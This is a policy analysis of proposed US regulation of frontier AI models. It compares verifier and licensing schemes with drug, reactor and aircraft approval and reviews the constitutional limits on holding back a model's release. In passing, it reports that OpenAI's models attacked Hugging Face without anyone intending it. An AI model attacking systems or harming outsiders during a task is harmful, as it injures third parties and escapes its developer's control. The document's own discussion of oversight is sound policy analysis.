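Opponents expect an agency to be too slow. Federal rules often take more than a year to write, and the best tests may be useless by then. The FRONTIER Act deals with this partly by keeping the tests out of the rules. Each verifier would choose its own methods and explain how they would keep up with the technology, and Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. Developers would face different tests from different verifiers, but Commerce wouldn't have to write a new regulation whenever someone built a harder hacking test.

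Low federal pay is another problem. Nguyen and colleagues suggest offering scholarships in return for years of public service, as intelligence agencies have done to compete with private employers. Private verifiers can pay market rates, but the government would still need staff skilled enough to notice when a verifier is wrong.

The danger of political control is harder to dismiss. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who runs the system and could issue an emergency order without that official's agreement. A president who wanted to punish a company would need the help of only one cabinet member. Conner replies that the president already exercises this sort of power without clear limits, so refusing to pass a law doesn't take it away. His argument is stronger, as long as the law closes the other ways a president can exercise that power.

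A regulator could also protect the largest companies from competition, because they can most easily afford lawyers and auditors. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this by imposing its expensive duties only on the largest companies. The start-up in the earlier example, with $20 million in revenue and a $600 million research budget, would at first have to file only release reports and incident reports. A licensing system like the MONITOR Act's would be harder on small companies. A large developer can sell its other products while it waits for approval, but a start-up may have no other product to sell.

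Opponents also fear losing ground to China. In hacking, closed models lead open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, by four to seven months. If a 30-day review delayed the whole release, it would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead, and a ten-month review would use up all of it. But a developer can keep training its next model while officials examine the current one, so the delay would hurt customers more than research. The objection has little force against the ordinary duties in the FRONTIER Act, which don't delay a launch.

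Some people who want lighter rules would enforce existing laws against harmful uses instead of creating a new agency. Breaking into a computer is already a crime, whether or not the attacker used AI. This approach leaves harmless users alone and doesn't require anyone to predict what a model will do. It works less well against attackers in countries that won't arrest them, and it does nothing to stop someone from publishing dangerous weights. Criminal law also usually depends on what a person intended, and nobody at OpenAI meant its models to attack Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act would partly address this by making developers liable for their models' unintended acts against outsiders. Even then, a company may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe.

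### Drugs, reactors and aircraft

Supporters and opponents of a regulator both point to industries where the government already approves products in advance:

| | What officials assess | Standard | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs (FDA) | Results of the company's laboratory work and human trials | Substantial evidence that the drug works, and benefits that outweigh its risks | Years of trials, then a review of about six to ten months once the FDA accepts the application |
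| Nuclear reactors (NRC) | The design, the site and the operator's plans | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection for the public | Several years; a 2025 executive order set a limit of 18 months |
| Airliners (Federal Aviation Administration) | The design, through analysis, ground tests and flights | Detailed airworthiness rules; a catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours | About five to nine years for a new type |

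The White House first talked of an FDA-style review, then ruled out a large new bureaucracy, and the June order disclaims any approval requirement. But the handling of GPT-5.6 later that month resembled drug approval more than the order's text suggests.

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would weigh benefits against risks much as the FDA does. The patients who benefit from a drug usually also bear its risks, and a trial can measure both. Most users of an AI model benefit from it, but a few criminals may use it to harm strangers, and a trial with honest volunteers wouldn't measure that harm. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. Developers would also release about 20 other models during a ten-month review.

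An earlier stage of drug regulation fits AI better. Before a company first tests a new drug on people, it sends the FDA its plans and waits 30 days. If the agency doesn't object, the trial can begin. AI developers could do the same before letting staff use a powerful new model for real work. This would cover internal use, which the June order doesn't, and developers wouldn't have to wait indefinitely for an answer.

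The standard for reactors is harder to apply to AI. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve fails and combine the figures into a chance of serious damage to the reactor's core, which the NRC wants to keep below about 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of an AI model, and there is no agreement on what those parts are. The NRC's inspections would be easier to adapt to AI. It stations inspectors at every operating plant and moves them after several years so that they don't grow too close to the operator. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work in a similar way, and CAISI could copy the rotation.

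Aircraft regulators also rely on known failure rates, since no company can fly a new airliner for billions of hours to prove it is safe. They depend heavily on the manufacturer too. In the United States, Boeing employees do much of the checking on the government's behalf, because the Federal Aviation Administration doesn't have enough specialists. That arrangement failed with the 737 MAX. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and officials didn't fully understand how powerful the software was. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

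The government had certified the MAX in 2017 as an update of a design from the 1960s, not as a new aircraft. An AI regulator would have to decide several times a year whether a model was new or an update. The July FRONTIER Act requires a new risk report for a new model or a "substantial modification", but it defines such a modification mainly as a change in how the developer offers the model, such as publishing its weights. It isn't clear that further reinforcement learning on the same base model would count, though this kind of training more than doubled GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code.

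## Legal limits on holding back a release

If a regulator holds back a model for months, the developer will probably sue. If the regulator is a private body, such as the proposed SRO, the developer could argue that only the government may hold such power. It could argue against any regulator that releasing a model is a form of speech. The Constitution also limits how far Congress can shield a regulator from the president.

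### Private bodies with public powers

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the government may not hand its powers to a private body and leave it unsupervised. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine to two coal cases. A 1935 law let the largest coal producers negotiate agreements on wages and hours that bound their smaller competitors. The Supreme Court struck down the law in 1936, calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Congress rewrote the law so that boards of producers could only propose prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that version in 1940.

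An AI body of six competing members would look a lot like the coal scheme of 1935 if its rules took effect without government approval. Thomas's plan avoids this by having the supervisor approve every rule.

That approval may not have to be slow. In 2025 the Court upheld an arrangement in which a private company calculates what telephone companies owe to a subsidy fund and the Federal Communications Commission sets the final figure. Challengers complained that the commission approved the company's work automatically. The Court replied that the agency's approval was enough, "regardless of how freely given", because nothing took effect without it.

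### The horse-racing cases

In 2020 Congress put a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of rules on doping and track safety, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down in November 2022 because the FTC had too little control over the rules. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" them, copying the SEC's power over FINRA. All three appeals courts to consider the amended rulemaking system have accepted it, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an account of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

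The courts still disagree about enforcement. The authority can investigate, fine and sue trainers without asking the FTC first. A trainer can appeal to a judge within the FTC and then ask the commission itself to take the case, but the penalty normally applies in the meantime. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit found this acceptable, partly because the FTC could write rules requiring the authority to get permission before it acts. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in June 2026, ruling that review after a penalty comes too late to count as control.

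The Fifth Circuit has suspended its ruling while the parties appeal. The federal government has asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. In early September, the Congressional Research Service listed that request and others as pending. If the Court takes the case, its decision will probably settle how much a body overseeing AI could do by itself.

### Alpine Securities

FINRA accuses Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City broker, of taking more than $54 million from its clients through excessive fees and other means, and then defying an order to stop. When FINRA tried to expel the firm through a fast-track procedure, Alpine argued that FINRA had no constitutional right to do so.

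In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC reviewed the decision or the deadline to request a review passed, as Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because an expelled firm has to close its trading business, which a later victory at the SEC can't undo. The ruling was preliminary and didn't limit FINRA's other powers.

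Alpine then asked the Supreme Court to halt the disciplinary case altogether. The Trump administration sided with FINRA, and the Court declined to hear the appeal, according to InvestmentNews' *Supreme Court slaps down brokerage's appeal vs. FINRA expulsion case*. In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's lawsuit and found that FINRA is a private body subordinate to the SEC "at every turn", according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine plans to appeal.

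Blocking one model is less drastic than expelling a broker if the company has other products to sell, but a start-up with a single model would be in much the same position as Alpine. The safest design therefore has the SRO recommend a block and the supervisor order it. The Cato Institute proposes something similar but warns that the more review Congress adds, the less it gains from using a private body. Requiring the supervisor to confirm or reject each block within, say, three days would keep most of the private body's speed.

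### The argument that FINRA is unconstitutional

Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that favours free markets, thinks no such adjustment can make a FINRA-like regulator for AI constitutional. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026), he relies on the Appointments Clause, which requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers, with Senate confirmation for the most senior. FINRA's staff enforce federal law but were not appointed this way, so Morgan concludes that FINRA itself is invalid and that there can't be a version of it for AI.

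Justin Walker, one of the three appeals judges in the Alpine case, similarly wrote that FINRA probably exercises executive power that belongs only to the president and his officers, and that later SEC review doesn't fix this, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024). Judge Howell rejected the claim that FINRA's officers should be under the president's direct control, writing that it "starts with wishful thinking", Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reported. No court appears to have struck FINRA down on this ground, but in September Supreme Court Report listed a petition to the justices on whether the clause applies to the horse-racing authority.

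The Appointments Clause makes the SRO harder to design. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a private body needs close government supervision, but with enough government control, courts may decide that it is part of the government and that its leaders must be appointed as the Clause requires. In two cases about Amtrak, the passenger railway, the Supreme Court considered who had created the company, who chose most of its directors and who controlled its budget. FINRA chooses its own board. Thomas's proposed body would be closer to counting as part of the government, because Congress might name its first independent governors and the supervisor would approve its budget.

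Thomas's plan covers most of the weaknesses that courts have found so far:

| Power | What the cases suggest | Thomas's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | An agency approves each rule and can change it | Both included, with limits on the supervisor's changes |
| Investigating and fining | Courts disagree on whether later review is enough | The supervisor can also enforce the rules itself |
| Expelling a member or blocking a model | An agency reviews an expulsion before it takes effect | An appeal to the supervisor, with no timing given |
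| Removing board members | The SEC can remove FINRA's directors | Only the board can remove them |

The Fifth Circuit found that FINRA is under firmer control than the horse-racing authority partly because the SEC can remove FINRA's directors. Thomas's proposal doesn't give the board's supervisor that power, so the board's independence, which he values most, could also be the feature easiest to attack in court.

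### What *Trump v. Slaughter* decided

In March 2025 President Trump fired two members of the FTC, including Rebecca Slaughter, saying that keeping them was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit was unconstitutional, and it overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent that had supported independent agencies.

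The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises that power for him. It counted the FTC's main activities as executive: writing binding rules, investigating companies, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court. A regulator that could block AI models would need most of the same powers. Ben Rossen, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, imagined Congress creating a "Frontier AI Commission" to license training runs and restrict releases. He concluded that its leaders could not be protected from removal either.

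The majority argued that this increases accountability, since voters can punish a president for what his officials do. It also argued that officials who are independent of the president often become more obedient to Congress. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the ruling would disrupt agencies that Congress had designed to rely on nonpartisan expertise, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Her concern would apply to AI if, for example, a president fired the head of a new commission for refusing to clear a model from a company the president likes.

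The Court didn't decide whether the Federal Reserve is an exception, though an AI regulator could not cite a history like the central bank's. The Court also noted that not every office carries executive power. Congress might therefore be able to protect the head of a unit from removal if the unit only tests models and publishes the results, and someone else decides how to act on them. No court has ruled on such an arrangement for AI.

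### Whether a private board would escape

Thomas describes his SRO's board as "beyond presidential removal power", which is correct only if courts accept that the board is private. Congress set up a comparable board in 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to regulate auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. The law called it a private non-profit, but when an accounting firm challenged it, both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the provisions that shielded its members from removal.

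It helps Thomas's case that members of his board would mostly choose their own successors, whereas the SEC appointed the accounting board's members. But his board would have more power over its industry than an advisory body has, and a court following the Fifth Circuit's reasoning could treat that power as executive.

Dean Ball's way of dividing the work would be easier to defend. He would leave political questions, such as how safe is safe enough, to political institutions, and let supervised technical bodies work out how to measure safety. The president would openly control the standard but would find it harder to change a test result, because the testers wouldn't work for him.

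### Whether releasing a model is speech

Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, in which the government stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. If releasing a model counts as publishing, a rule requiring government approval first looks like a prior restraint.

The best-known precedent involves Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. The government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a binding appeals ruling.

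Ball has called for lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are protected expression. The lawyer Preston Byrne argues that a person who types a prompt and reads the reply is both speaker and listener, so controlling how people use a language model means controlling expression.

Supporters of review answer that a model is mainly a product that does things. They argue that a rule against releasing an AI agent without safeguards is meant to prevent acts such as breaking into a hospital's network, not to restrict opinions. Courts have accepted similar reasoning for ordinary software. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order was aimed at what the program did.

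The answer may depend on what exactly the government restricts:

- **Source code** has the strongest claim, because programmers write it to be read by other people as well as run by machines. A review rarely needs to stop anyone from publishing the code used to train a model.
- **Weights** carry no message that a person could read. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect them. A developer could reply that training a model involves choosing what it will and won't write, much as an editor does.
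- **Outputs** are often ordinary text. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect what people write with a model's help, without giving the model any rights of its own. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's replies as speech.

A developer also has a stronger free-speech argument against a biology rule than against a hacking rule, because a biology test often measures the information a model gives people, while a hacking test measures what the model does to a computer. This is true even though the potential harm from biology is greater. The argument would be stronger still if officials held back a model because they disliked the political opinions in its output.

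Mark and Scher think an approval system with proper procedural safeguards would probably survive even if courts decide that releasing a model is speech. The Supreme Court described such safeguards in 1965, when it held that a film censor must decide within a short, fixed time and get a prompt ruling from a judge. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly meets this standard, because its provisional orders expire within 45 days and developers can bring constitutional claims at any time. But it leaves the developer to go to court, whereas the 1965 decision put that burden on the censor. Secret rules with no deadline or appeal would be much harder to defend.

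Mark and Scher expect a law that classified AI research to face more legal difficulty, because the government would have to show that publishing a particular piece of research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

Mowshowitz doubts that courts will go as far as Byrne would like, since the government already regulates many activities that are just as expressive. He also warns that a victory could backfire, because if officials couldn't control what people did with finished models, they would probably try to stop companies from training them.

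### What needs a new law

The president can do a good deal under existing law. CAISI can test models by agreement, and officials could publish the framework immediately. The president can use the Defense Production Act to sponsor Thomas's voluntary agreement among developers. Federal agencies can refuse to buy untested models, which would matter mainly to companies that want government contracts.

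A government request to hold back a model can raise a free speech problem even if it is called voluntary. The Supreme Court has held since 1963 that officials may not suppress speech through informal threats. If releasing a model is speech, a developer could use that rule to challenge a request like the one OpenAI received over GPT-5.6. The developer would have to show that officials had threatened it, which might be difficult if it had agreed to the request.

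Only Congress can require membership of a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) and give its rules legal force. A general requirement for approval before release would almost certainly need a statute too. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic and political importance, and Mark and Scher think the doctrine rules out building an approval system from older laws. Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Fable 5, are an uncertain substitute because they were written for goods and technology leaving the country.

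Congress could also plan for a court striking down the SRO's power to enforce its rules. A statute could provide that the supervisor would then take over enforcement immediately. Developers would still face review while Congress decided whether to repair the private body, and they would have less to gain from suing just to escape the rules.
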